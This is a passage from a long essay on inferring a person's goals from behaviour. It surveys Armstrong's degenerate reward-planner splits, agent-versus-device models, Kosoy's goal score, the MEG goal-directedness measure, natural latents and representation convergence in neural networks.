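The degenerate splits are among the shortest only because every split has to reproduce the whole policy. Some researchers drop that requirement and score a goal by how much less surprising it makes a person's behaviour. The goal doesn't have to explain everything she does, but its score shouldn't increase for behaviour we had to write into it.

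### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compared two ways of predicting what a system does, an idea they took from Dennett. We can treat the system as a *device*, which reacts to its inputs according to a rule, or as an *agent*, which pursues a goal. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, because even if we say it wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why its path is a parabola. A program that plays the board game Go is easier to predict as an agent, because we can state its goal in a few words, whereas its mechanism is mostly a long list of arbitrary-looking numbers.

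Let *x* be everything the system has observed and *y* everything it has done. On the device side, we take each possible rule *d*, find the probability it gives to *y*, and average these probabilities using a weight *w* for each rule. On the agent side, we do the same for each possible goal *u*:

Dev(*y*|*x*) = Σ *w*(*d*) × *d*(*y*|*x*)

Agt(*y*|*x*) = Σ *w*(*u*) × π(*y*|*x*, *u*).

If we start by assuming that the system is equally likely to be an agent or a device, the probability that it is an agent is Agt/(Agt + Dev).

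To get π for a goal, we work out the best acts in each situation. We assume that the agent takes one of them with probability 1 − ε and some other act with probability ε. We don't know ε, so we average over all values from 0 to 1. If exactly one of *A* acts is best at each step, and the agent takes it in *k* of *T* steps, the probability of what it did is

π = 1/(*T* + 1) × 1/C(*T*, *k*) × 1/(*A* − 1)^(*T* − *k*),

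where C(*T*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* steps out of *T*. With four acts and ten steps, an agent that always takes the best act gets a probability of 1/11. One that makes two mistakes gets 1/11 × 1/45 × 1/9, or 1 in 4,455. Purely random choice would give any sequence of ten acts a probability of about one in a million, so the goal still explains a lot.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They considered only four goals, each to reach a different balloon. Under the device rules, the triangle's next move depended on its last move and whatever was in front of it. The table gives the surprise of each path, which is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, so lower numbers are better.

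| Path | Surprise as a device | Surprise as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Along the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The straight path favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The roundabout path is much less efficient, but it favours an agent by nearly 100,000 to 1 because the blue balloon is so hard to reach that a simple device would be unlikely to get there. For the path that changes direction, the researchers had to allow agents to switch goals. When agents could not switch, the path's surprise under the agent explanation was 92.14, and the device explanation was better.

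These verdicts seem sensible, but they come from six paths that the researchers picked as illustrations, and they depend on which goals were on the list. We might say that the triangle following the walls wants to avoid bumping into them. That goal wasn't on the list, so it wasn't compared with the device rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right".

The general theory allows any computable reward, including a reward for following a particular device rule. If we weight rules and goals by their description length, then for every device there is an agent that behaves the same way and takes only slightly more bits to describe. A fixed amount of extra code also turns any agent into a device. So if any goal is allowed, the comparison between devices and agents can depend heavily on small differences in how we write the programs. Orseau and colleagues noticed a related problem with measures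 that penalise devices for computing time but don't penalise agents for planning. Everything might then look like an agent, so they suggest penalising a goal by twice its length.

The formula works poorly for reversed goals, though none are among the four listed. It lets ε be as high as 1, which allows for agents that never take the best act. When there are only two acts, these agents always take the worse one. If a woman picks cake over fruit ten times, the formula gives her choices a probability of 1/11 whether her goal is cake or fruit. To prefer the cake explanation, we have to give more weight to small values of ε, which means assuming that people usually do what serves their goals.

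### Goals that few policies serve as well

The researcher Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, builds this assumption into the score itself. She considers all computable goals but charges each one for its description length *K*(*U*). A goal gets credit if few policies would serve it as well as the person's own policy does. One version of her measure gives a goal *U* the score

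log₂(1/Pr[a random policy serves *U* at least as well]) − *K*(*U*).

*PreDCA: Vanessa Kosoy's Alignment Protocol* gives a similar rule in terms of probabilities:

Pr[*U*] ∝ 2^(−*K*(*U*)) / Pr[a random policy serves *U* at least as well].

Each additional bit of score therefore doubles the probability that *U* is the person's goal. In Kosoy's agenda, we score a goal together with a starting set of beliefs, lower the score according to the length of both, and judge how well a policy serves the goal by the outcomes we would expect given those beliefs.

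Suppose a woman's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe and the goal of staying healthy takes 50. We compare her policy with the output of a random program, where each extra bit of length halves a program's probability. If such a random policy has a 2^−400 chance of serving her health as well as her own policy does, the goal gains 400 bits for that improbability and loses 50 for the length of its description, so it scores 350.

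| Goal | Length in bits | Chance that a random policy serves it as well | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying healthy | 50 | 2^−400 | 350 |
| Following her own policy | about 1,000 | about 2^−1,000 | about 0 |
| Nothing (every outcome is worth the same) | 5 | 1 | −5 |
| Being unhealthy | 55 | almost 1 | about −55 |

The reward for following her policy explains everything she does, but we have to write the whole policy into it, and that added complexity cancels out the gain in explanation. The empty reward explains nothing, because every policy serves it equally well. The reversed goal scores even lower, because almost any other policy would serve it better by making her less healthy.

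Her complete policy includes what she would do if she learned new facts, so it can count against the reversed goal even if we reverse her beliefs as well. We might say that she wants to be ill and eats fruit because she thinks it causes illness. But if she would stop eating fruit after learning that it really did make people ill, this attribution explains her policy badly.

The score of the reward for following her policy depends on what counts as a random policy. A reader of *PreDCA: Vanessa Kosoy's Alignment Protocol* asked what would happen if all sequences of acts were equally likely. Suppose the woman's 1,000-bit policy settles 10,000 yes-or-no choices. A policy that tossed a coin for each choice would match hers with probability 2^−10,000, so the reward for following her policy would score about 9,000. An ordinary goal would rarely score higher. If random policies are instead generated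 by random programs, any pattern that shortens the description of the reward also makes her policy more probable, so it doesn't raise the score.

Another reader claimed that equally likely acts cause this problem whenever there are more than two to choose from. They argued that naming one more act adds one bit to the reward but divides the probability by the number of acts. This seems wrong, since naming one of four acts takes two bits. The problem arises because everyone's choices have patterns.

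A more serious objection is that a short program can pursue a goal very well if it has unlimited time. Suppose a general program that searches for the best policy is 300 bits long. Adding the goal of staying healthy brings it to 350 bits, and we can assume it would look after the woman's health at least as well as she does. The probability that a random policy serves the goal as well as her policy does is then at least about 2^−350, so the goal can't score more than 300. The same limit applies to any goal that the search program can serve as well as the person does. The score of 350 in the table is therefore possible only if the search program is at least 350 bits long.

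When a reader raised this objection, Kosoy agreed that it was important. She said she expected the version without limits on computation to be only a toy model. A realistic version would also penalize the use of computing resources, so a search lasting longer than the age of the universe would no longer count as an easy way to serve a goal. Even if the objection is right, the degenerate goals in the example still lose, because a score of 300 is far above zero. But the objection suggests that very capable agents may not score much higher than moderately capable ones.

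Even a perfect agent's behaviour doesn't settle what its goal is. Kosoy conjectured that if a policy is the best one for two goals, those goals must be essentially the same, at least locally. Readers found counterexamples, and she withdrew the conjecture in that form. Suppose the best policy for a man's goal never takes him into a casino. If we alter the goal so that anything that happens after he enters one is worthless to him, the same policy is still the best. The altered goal usually takes longer to describe, which lowers its score.

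### Goals that predict acts

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues ask how well we can predict an agent's acts by assuming that it pursues a certain goal. To avoid assuming that the agent pursues the goal perfectly, they consider every level of success it could have. For each level, they use the most random policy that achieves it, since this adds the fewest assumptions.

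For a single decision, that policy takes each act with a probability proportional to exp(β × the act's expected utility). With β at 0, it chooses at random, and as β rises, it chooses the best act more and more reliably. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, is

MEG(*U*) = max over β of E[ln π_β(act) − ln(1/*n*)],

where *n* is the number of available acts, π_β is the policy for that β, and E is an average over what the agent really does. For several decisions, we add up the terms.

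Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best prediction comes from a policy that also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, with β = ln 2. The average logarithm of its probabilities is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss would give ln ½ = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two acts. Any goal that the agent can't affect scores 0.

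β can also be negative, which means that the agent tends to choose worse acts. A mouse that walks away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time therefore scores 0.19 for wanting cheese and 0.19 for wanting to avoid it. The same is true of the mouse that walks towards it. MEG can tell us that a mouse's behaviour around cheese is no accident, but not whether the mouse likes cheese. MacDermott and colleagues point out in a footnote that we could make the score negative whenever an agent does worse than chance. That would amount to the assumption that Kosoy's measure already makes.

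MEG doesn't penalise long goals either. If any goal is allowed, every policy without random choices gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. To avoid this, MacDermott and colleagues consider only goals about features of the world, not the agent's own acts. They add that penalising complicated goals would be an alternative. Leaving out acts may not help much if each act has its own distinctive result. For the woman who eats cake at home and fruit at work, "cake eaten at home" describes a state of the world, but a goal that rewards that state hardly differs from one that rewards the act.

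Their experiments used a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right. The squares between these corners are a cliff. Reaching the goal is worth 10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1. With probability 0.3, wind blows the agent one square further up than its chosen move would take it. The researchers scored each policy on this reward, and also trained a small neural network to find the reward over squares that best predicted the policy.

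The first test used agents that made mistakes at different rates. At a rate of 0.1, the policy scored 2.4 on the true reward and 26.1 on the reward the network found. At 0.5, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and at 0.7 both were at most about 0.1. So the more randomly an agent behaves, the less well any goal predicts its behaviour, as we would hope.

But the gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is a problem for anyone who wants to use such a score to identify an agent's goal. The researchers had built the policy from the true reward plus some mistakes, yet a different reward explained it over ten times better. This is probably because the agent made mistakes at the same rate everywhere, whereas MEG models an agent as avoiding mistakes more reliably when they would lose more reward. That difference matters a lot next to a cliff. If we assume the wrong kind of mistake, a wrong goal can fit the behaviour better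 than the true one.

In their other experiment, agents followed the best policy for a goal region of one to four squares.

| Squares in the goal region | Score on the true reward | Score on the reward the network found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score mostly falls as the region grows, because a larger region is easier to reach and reaching it is weaker evidence of trying, but it rises slightly at the end. For the larger regions, the network's reward scores higher than the true reward. The agent always heads for the nearest squares, and a goal limited to those squares predicts its behaviour better. Similarly, a man who would be happy with any café but always uses the nearest one would appear to want that particular café. With a single square, the network's reward scores lower than the true reward, so the network must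 have missed the best reward there. This can happen because the method guarantees only a lower bound.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that an agent sometimes appears at least as directed towards a means as towards its end. Suppose a mother's saving affects her children only through her bank balance. For any goal about the children, we can assign each balance the average value of its effects on them. The resulting goal about the account predicts her saving just as well, so the account's best score is at least as high as the children's. The researchers see this as an advantage, because we can find evidence that an agent has goals without looking far into the future. But it also means that MEG can never score the children above the account. Kosoy's formula can't express the mother's hope for what happens after her death, since its goals depend only on a person's own acts and observations.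 Kosoy's agenda treats goals about unobserved things as a separate problem.

### When a mistake scores as a goal

Suppose a man buys shares because he wants money for his retirement. He always sells shares that have risen and keeps those that have fallen, because he can't bear to take a loss. As a result, he makes less money than he would by trading at random. We would normally say that he wants the money and has a bias that costs him some of it.

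On Kosoy's measure, the goal of making money gets no points for explaining the man's behaviour, because almost any policy serves that goal as well as his does. If the goal takes 30 bits to describe, it scores −30. Suppose the goal of never selling at a loss takes 40 bits to describe, and a random policy has a probability of 2^−200 of serving it as well as his does. That goal scores 200 − 40 = 160, so the measure treats his mistake as what he wants.

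We can defend the first goal by attributing a false belief to him. Perhaps he wants money and thinks that fallen shares will recover and risen ones will fall back. If that belief were true, his policy would serve the goal very well. If the belief takes another 60 bits to describe, this attribution scores 200 − 90 = 110, which is better than −30 but still below 160. It would score highest only if we could describe the belief in fewer than 10 bits. He also may not have that belief, since people often hold on to losing shares while admitting that they should sell.

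His complete policy might help. If he would sell his losing shares after seeing figures on what they had cost him, the goal of making money explains the change, but the goal of never selling at a loss doesn't. But if his bias were strong enough, he would agree with the figures and still keep the shares.

The other measures do no better with him. MEG gives a high score to avoiding losses, but it may also give equal positive scores to wanting to make money and wanting to lose it, because he reliably does worse than chance at making money. The method in *Agents and Devices* treats each mistake as a separate accident, so it counts making the same mistake every time as an unlikely coincidence. Unless avoiding losses is on the list of goals, the method will probably describe him as a device that sells whatever has risen.

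All these measures therefore need a normative assumption about which failures are mistakes. Kosoy assumes that a person tends to achieve what he wants, at least in his own judgment. This is usually reasonable, and it rules out the reversed goal, which description length couldn't do. But it is least reliable for systematic biases, where we most need to tell a person's values from his mistakes.

Some people object that humans are not rational and don't have utility functions. Kosoy argues that when we ask which outcomes would be good for us, we already assume that we have fairly well-defined values and can choose in accordance with them. She compares this to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers can use even though it isn't perfectly well defined, since it is unclear exactly which particles belong to the sun. Her argument is a good reason to credit people with values, but we can't use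 it to decide whether the man with the shares values money or avoiding losses, because both attributions make him an approximately rational agent.

A goal that a person pursues competently may still not be the one we were looking for. A reader of *PreDCA: Vanessa Kosoy's Alignment Protocol* compared happiness measured by chemical states in the brain with the happiness people would value if they were much wiser. Keeping everyone's brain in a vat and feeding it the right chemicals would satisfy only the first goal. An ordinary person's policy might serve both about equally well, with a 2^−400 chance that a random policy would do as well. If the first goal takes 50 bits to describe and the second 300, subtracting these from 400 gives scores of 350 and 100. The first goal therefore scores higher, although most people would be horrified by the vat.

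### Ability, will and the inside of the agent

Later researchers have mostly applied these ideas to language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. Their work is relevant to the assumption of competence, since an agent that fails to reach a goal may not be trying to reach it or may not be able to.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate goal-directedness from capability. It breaks a task into subtasks, uses a model's performance on those to estimate its capabilities, and predicts how well the model would do on the whole task if it used them fully. A model that does worse than predicted counts as less goal-directed, however good or bad its result. The tasks require models to gather information, exert mental effort and carry out plans.

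A similar test could help with people. If the man can calculate the return on each share when we ask him to, but ignores the results when he trades, poor arithmetic doesn't explain his losses. We still don't know whether he doesn't use this ability because of a bias or because he doesn't care enough about money. The test also measures commitment to a task set by the experimenter, so we need a goal in mind before we can use it.

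*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines what an agent's internal states represent as well as how it behaves. It compares the agent's behaviour with the best possible policy, changes the environment in controlled ways, and gives the agent tasks with several goals. MacDermott and colleagues had expected methods that examine internal states to have advantages, since a score based on behaviour depends on which features we measure and the situations in which we observe the agent. If the man's brain kept a running estimate of his wealth at retirement and used it to compare trades, that would be evidence that he wanted the money. But we would have to recognise that it was an estimate of his wealth, just as Alice's motive in the poker game depended on what a part of her brain represented.

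*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more pessimistic. It finds conceptual and technical problems in MacDermott and colleagues' definition, and argues that approaches based on internal mechanisms also have trouble drawing boundaries. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents.

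That conclusion seems too strong for the mouse. Once we have decided to ask about cheese, the score of 0.19 depends only on what the mouse does. The conclusion is more convincing for the man with the shares, because his score changes when someone adds a goal to the list, allows a false belief or expects a different kind of mistake, and we can't work out from his trading which of these to do.

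## 2020 to 2026: Whether natural contents rule out the degenerate splits

A rule about which goals people can have would give these measures a list to start from, and Lewis's limit on gerrymandered contents looks like such a rule. On the greedy split, the woman who eats cake at home and fruit at work wants to eat cake at home and fruit at work, and she has an equally odd desire for every other situation. Lewis presumed that people don't have desires like these. But he died in 2001, before anyone had described the degenerate splits, and *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* doesn't mention natural properties. The verdicts below therefore extend his view to cases that neither he nor Armstrong and Mindermann tested it on.

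### Which splits the limit excludes

All the splits fit the policy equally well, so eligibility only has to break the tie. In *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, Chalmers contrasts this use of eligibility with a more controversial view, on which a word can refer to a natural candidate even if speakers who knew all the facts would reject that referent. "Europe" might then refer to a neat rectangle, and nearly everyone would be wrong about where Europe ends. Chalmers finds that view unattractive, but breaking the tie between splits doesn't require it.

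The indifferent split passes the test. On this split the woman wants nothing, so a limit on what people can want has nothing to exclude. Read literally, Lewis's Rationalisation Principle doesn't exclude this split either, because if every act is worth 0, whatever she does is worth at least as much as the alternatives. The objection that anyone who has lived a normal life wants something relies on a presumption about reasonable desires, not on naturalness.

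The greedy split does much worse on naturalness. For a real person, its reward covers taking an umbrella after one forecast, keeping shares that have fallen, eating cake in her own kitchen and millions of other acts that have nothing in common except that she would do them. The definition of this reward is about as long as her policy, whereas the definition of grue has two clauses.

We can also describe the same reward in a few words, as wanting to do what her policy prescribes. Whether this makes it natural depends on what "her policy" means. If the phrase is a name for the long list, we have to replace it with the list before we measure anything, as Lewis did with the predicate *F* that applied to everything in our world. If it means whatever she does, she would also have followed her policy by eating fruit at home, since that would then have been her policy. Every act then gets the same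 reward, so she again has no preferences.

On another reading, her policy is the state of her brain just before she acts, and she wants to act as that state disposes her to. This desire isn't trivial, because it would be frustrated if someone jogged her arm. It also has a fairly short definition if dispositions have one, and people sometimes want to act in character. So eligibility probably doesn't exclude this desire. To reject the attribution, we have to say that nobody sensible wants only to act as their brain state disposes them to.

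Chalmers gives some reason to think that our judgement, rather than naturalness, determines what our words refer to. He notes that when a word has a natural referent, well-informed speakers usually agree that the word refers to it. People who learn about fool's gold, for example, judge for themselves that it isn't gold. He allows naturalness a separate role mainly where people's dispositions don't settle what they mean or are irrational, as with someone who adds badly. Splits are a problem because people are irrational, so even his view leaves some room for naturalness here.

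Eligibility doesn't help rule out the reversed split. The woman's reward on that split is her intended reward with the sign changed, so if one is defined in terms of health, the other is too. The intended content isn't always more natural, either. Lacking a natural property is usually less natural than having it, since green things resemble one another more than things that aren't green do. So when someone takes an umbrella, the reversed split's content, that she wants to get wet, is if anything simpler than the intended one, that she wants not to get wet. Lewis's limit applies only to contents, so it doesn't exclude the reversed split's strange planner, which picks the worst act.

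An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* describes a case where eligibility does seem to help. A machine takes over a person's behaviour, perhaps by drugs or brain surgery, so that she now pursues some new goal perfectly. We could say that she has been rational throughout and her reward changed at the takeover, or that her reward stayed the same and her planner now ignores it. A reward that changes its target at a certain moment is rather like grue, so eligibility favours the second description, as most of us would.

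That verdict is easy to reach because the sudden change is now in the planner, where it doesn't affect eligibility. The same reasoning would suggest that a man who came to love opera at fifty never changed his tastes and that something has taken over his behaviour. It is also often unclear whether a reward changes at all. Armstrong (2020) points out in *Learning human preferences* that we can credit someone with either a preference for eating that comes and goes with hunger or a constant preference for eating when hungry.

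### Natural words in the programming language

Naturalness could be introduced earlier, through the choice of programming language. Lewis measured the length of definitions whose basic terms name perfectly natural properties, and we could require programs to use the same basic terms. "Cake" would then need a very long definition, as would the words for most things people care about.

This hardly affects the result about simplicity. The operations that build degenerate splits, such as running a program or changing a sign, don't involve cake or anything else in the world. A language in which the laws of physics can be stated should have short expressions for these operations. The policy's description gets longer, but turning a split into the indifferent split still adds about 60 bits.

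We could instead give extra weight to the contents of the reward. Suppose Kokotajlo is right and the intended split is the shortest, with 950,000 bits for the planner and 50,000 for the reward. Reversing it adds 10 bits to each part. If every bit of the reward counts twice, the totals change as follows.

| Split | Planner | Reward | Plain total | Total with the reward counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
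| Intended | 950,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,050,000 |
| Intended, reversed | 950,010 | 50,010 | 1,000,020 | 1,050,030 |
| Greedy | 50 | 1,000,070 | 1,000,120 | 2,000,190 |
| Indifferent | 1,000,050 | 10 | 1,000,060 | 1,000,070 |

The extra penalty rules out the greedy split, but it also makes the indifferent split win by almost 50,000 bits. Wanting nothing has the shortest definition, so the more we penalize long definitions of what people want, the more we favor saying that they want nothing.

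Lewis's limit avoids this result if it is only a threshold and doesn't rank the contents that pass. But the intended, reversed and indifferent splits all pass, so the choice between them again depends on the few bits by which their plain totals differ.

### Trees and ghosts

So far, a natural property has meant one with a short definition in physical terms, but hardly anyone who wants something could define it that way. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) starts instead from how people represent the world. Our eyes receive light, and from it we infer that there are trees, cars and other people with feelings. Wentworth argues that people's values concern *latent variables*, the parts of their model of the world that they infer rather than observe directly.

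A woman may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is happy, though she will never find out. She wants him to be happy, and just believing that he is wouldn't satisfy her. In Wentworth's own example, someone ranks possible worlds by looking at pictures of them. The pictures of one world don't show the genocide taking place there, so she ranks it as high as a peaceful world, although she would much prefer the peaceful one. A person's behaviour also can't show how much they care about people their choices never affect, a difficulty like those in the examples of Lewis's soup and the mother's savings.

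Some latent variables don't correspond to anything. If a man values the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, nobody can find out whether he has what he wants. Trees, by contrast, form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tells us something about the others. Wentworth thinks that even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognise this pattern.

That suggests counting a content as natural if it picks out a pattern that helps all sorts of observers make predictions. But we still wouldn't know what to do about the ghosts. A reader who had written about the same problem objected to imposing any general rule for matching a person's variables to the world. People often discover that something they valued doesn't exist, the reader said, and how they adjust should depend on what they would endorse. The man might decide he cares about his ancestors'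 memory, or give up the whole concern, and no fact about patterns determines which.

### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) state conditions under which a latent variable in one person's model must have a counterpart in another person's. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two parts of what people can observe. A variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions.

- *Mediation*: once we know Λ, neither part tells us anything more about the other, so *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
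- *Redundancy*: we can work out Λ from either part alone, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

For example, suppose a house has a front window and a back window. We can see whether it is raining through either one. We can see whether the car outside is red or blue only through the front window, and whether the cat is on the wall only through the back window. The car and the cat have nothing to do with each other or the weather, and the car is equally likely to be red or blue.

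| Variable | Can we tell from the front? | Can we tell from the back? | Does it explain the link between the views? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it is raining | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The weather and the car's colour together | Yes | No | Yes |
| Whether it is raining with a red car there, or dry with a blue one | Yes | No | No |
| Something that never varies | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the rain is a natural latent. The third variable is put together like grue, and it fails both conditions.

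Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that if Λ meets the mediation condition and another variable Λ′ meets the redundancy condition, then Λ determines Λ′. In the exact case, this follows because we can work out Λ′ from either the front view or the back view alone. The two views are independent given Λ, so Λ′ must be independent of itself given Λ, which is possible only if Λ fixes its value.

Suppose two people make the same predictions about both views, and each has a latent variable that fully explains the link between the views. The second theorem implies that the first person can be sure her variable is a function of the second person's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is a natural latent. Being a natural latent is enough by the first theorem. It is also necessary, because his variable might be everything he sees through the back window, or everything he sees through the front.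 Hers must therefore be a function of each view alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorems also hold approximately. Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 tosses. The two results nearly always agree. Given the second batch, her average uncertainty about the first result is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins close to fair. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about the result.

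Wentworth and Lorell expect the temperature of a gas to be an approximate natural latent, because we can work it out from any sizeable chunk of the gas and distant chunks have little else in common. But natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if the parts are independent once we know the value of something they strictly share.

This approach gives a better objection to the greedy reward than the length of its definition does. The woman always follows her policy, so whether she follows it never changes and can't be used to predict anything, like the variable in the last row of the table. The approach gives no objection to the indifferent split, which doesn't need any variables, or to the reversed split. A reward and its reverse depend on exactly the same variables, and although two natural latents over the same observations always carry the same information, one may label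 its values the other way round.

It also doesn't rule out grue. Suppose a mine yields one batch of emeralds before 2100 and another afterwards. Most people expect the batches to match in colour, so colour is a natural latent for them. Someone else might expect a blue batch after a green one and a green batch after a blue one, so his natural latent is whether the emeralds are grue or bleen. The theorems don't show that he is wrong, because they apply only to people who already make the same predictions. We would still need Lewis's limit on prior plausibility to exclude such a person.

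People who make all the same predictions can still differ in their other beliefs. By the theorem, the first person's variable is a function of the second person's, but the second person may have further variables. One of these could be whether soup turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking, and he could still care about it.

### Networks that group things alike

If some ways of grouping things are natural for any good learner, learners trained separately should arrive at them. A neural network represents each picture or sentence as a list of numbers, and gives similar lists to things it treats as alike. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks' representations converge as the networks become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) illustrates the hypothesis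 by treating images, text and brain activity as projections of one underlying reality. If that is right, whatever moves networks towards the shared representation should also make their representations more like the brain's.

One of their measures compares nearest neighbours in a set of 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, it lists the ten other pictures that a vision network represents most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that a language network represents most similarly. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Two unrelated networks would score 10 in 1,023, or about 1 per cent.

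*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that a network's size alone can raise such scores. Larger networks use longer lists of numbers, which raises the chance level of some measures. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so more pairs give more chances of a high score. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions, recorded the best match each time, and counted a score only if it was higher than nearly all of these.

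They reanalysed 204 pairs of vision and language networks. After the correction, the correlation between the similarity score and the language network's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure of overall similarity, and from 0.89 to 0.39 on another. On a measure of shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. So they proposed a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis, on which networks converge on which things are near each other but not on how far apart they are.

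You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, replied that this comparison varied two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores distances, whereas the measures that collapsed are global and use them. They therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, it joins all 1,024 items into the tree with the shortest total length of links, then counts the links that two networks' trees share. After the same correction, all 204 pairs still scored above chance, and their ranking was almost the same as for shared neighbours (a correlation of 0.968).

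They then gave shared links less credit the more their lengths differed. At a setting where a 10 per cent difference cuts the credit to about 0.39, the neighbour score fell to 39 per cent of its original value and the tree score to 35 per cent. At a setting ten times stricter, both fell below 6 per cent. The scores were bound to fall somewhat, but the tendency of more capable networks to agree more also weakened.

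The tree may depend more on local similarity than it seems to. Barring ties, a shortest tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are between nearest neighbours. That could explain much of the close match between the two scores. Both papers still support the more modest claim that networks trained on different kinds of data come to represent the same things as alike.

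Lewis's natural properties would lead us to expect roughly this agreement. We could use it to compare properties without defining them in physical terms, by calling a property natural to the extent that many separately trained networks put its instances close together. The networks would presumably put green things closer together than grue things. But they learned from photographs and sentences that people chose to take and write, and Gröger and colleagues note that earlier work traces the convergence partly to shared training data. So the agreement may reflect human interests as much as the structure of the world.

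That might not matter much for attributing human desires, since we want to know about human interests. The bigger limitation is that the networks match in which things they classify as alike, and a woman who loves cake and one who hates it could agree completely about which things are alike.

### Boundaries in the brain

Everything so far concerns natural *contents*, the things that beliefs and desires are about. Someone might hope instead for a natural *boundary* in the brain that separates values from beliefs and mistakes. A person could have natural contents without such a boundary. For example, the same neurons might underlie both her desire for soup and her expectation of rain.

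Armstrong suspects that we are like this. He points out that the moral concern with purity reuses part of the emotion of disgust, and thinks individual preferences and biases probably share much of their machinery too. He also regards anchoring bias as very close to a matter of taste, and quite unlike hindsight bias or racial bias. If he is right, a division that followed real similarities might group anchoring with preferences and split the other biases into several groups.

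Armstrong draws a more general conclusion from the impossibility result. Suppose we look for simple variables in a person's policy, for example with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of features that vary most. He argues that each variable will typically mix preferences, beliefs and biases, since otherwise we could use such variables to separate the three. This seems too strong. A variable might reflect only a woman's taste for sweet food, and we could still be unable to tell that it was a taste. The impossibility result gives us reason to doubt that we could recognise pure preferences, but it doesn't show that simple variables mix preferences with beliefs and biases.

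That problem would remain even if the boundary were perfectly clean. Suppose a scan of the woman's brain reveals two parts joined by a single bundle of nerves. The first part sends a number for each food in front of her, say 8 for cake and 3 for fruit, and the second makes her reach for the food with the higher number.

The numbers might represent how much she wants each food, in which case the first part holds her values and the second is a simple planner. They might instead represent how sweet she expects each food to be, in which case the first part holds beliefs and the second holds her desire for sweetness. Or they might represent how much she dislikes each food, in which case the second part reliably makes her choose the food she dislikes most. The boundary is in the same place on all three accounts, so its location can't decide between them. Naturalness of content doesn't help much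 either, because wanting something, disliking it and expecting it to be sweet are all ordinary attitudes.

A commenter asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of someone's brain would help, and guessed that it wouldn't without a rule for inferring beliefs, preferences and biases from the model. Someone has to supply that rule, as we did when we identified Alice's chance of winning in the poker game.

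In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, we would need to supply only a few labelled examples, such as "this case of anchoring is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational". A learner that grasped the general idea from these could then use psychology papers, novels and encyclopaedias, which contain a vast amount of information about what people want. Without the labels, the learner could still predict what people would write, but would have no reason to believe it.

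In the pessimistic scenario, the categories aren't separate enough for a few examples to reveal them. The learner then handles the labelled cases correctly but soon goes wrong on others, and more intelligence doesn't help. Armstrong quotes Herodotus as saying that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. To use this as evidence of what people prefer, we would need to know whether the quotation is genuine, what Herodotus had lived through and how attitudes to war have changed. We judge such things using the understanding of beliefs and preferences that the learner lacks.

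Another commenter suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. A man may smoke every day and disapprove of it. If his beliefs and preferences are the same when he smokes as when he disapproves, any difference must come from bias. Armstrong called the suggestion useful, and it might reduce the number of labels. But it assumes that approval and action express the same preferences. The man might want cigarettes and also want to be seen to disapprove of them. The commenter also accepted that we would still have to say what counts as a bias.

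People interpret one another, so each of us must have some mechanism for doing it, which we might try to find in the brain and copy. Armstrong replies that this mechanism may be as tangled up with everything else as preferences are. To find the part of the brain that recognises what other people want, we would first have to recognise what that part was doing.
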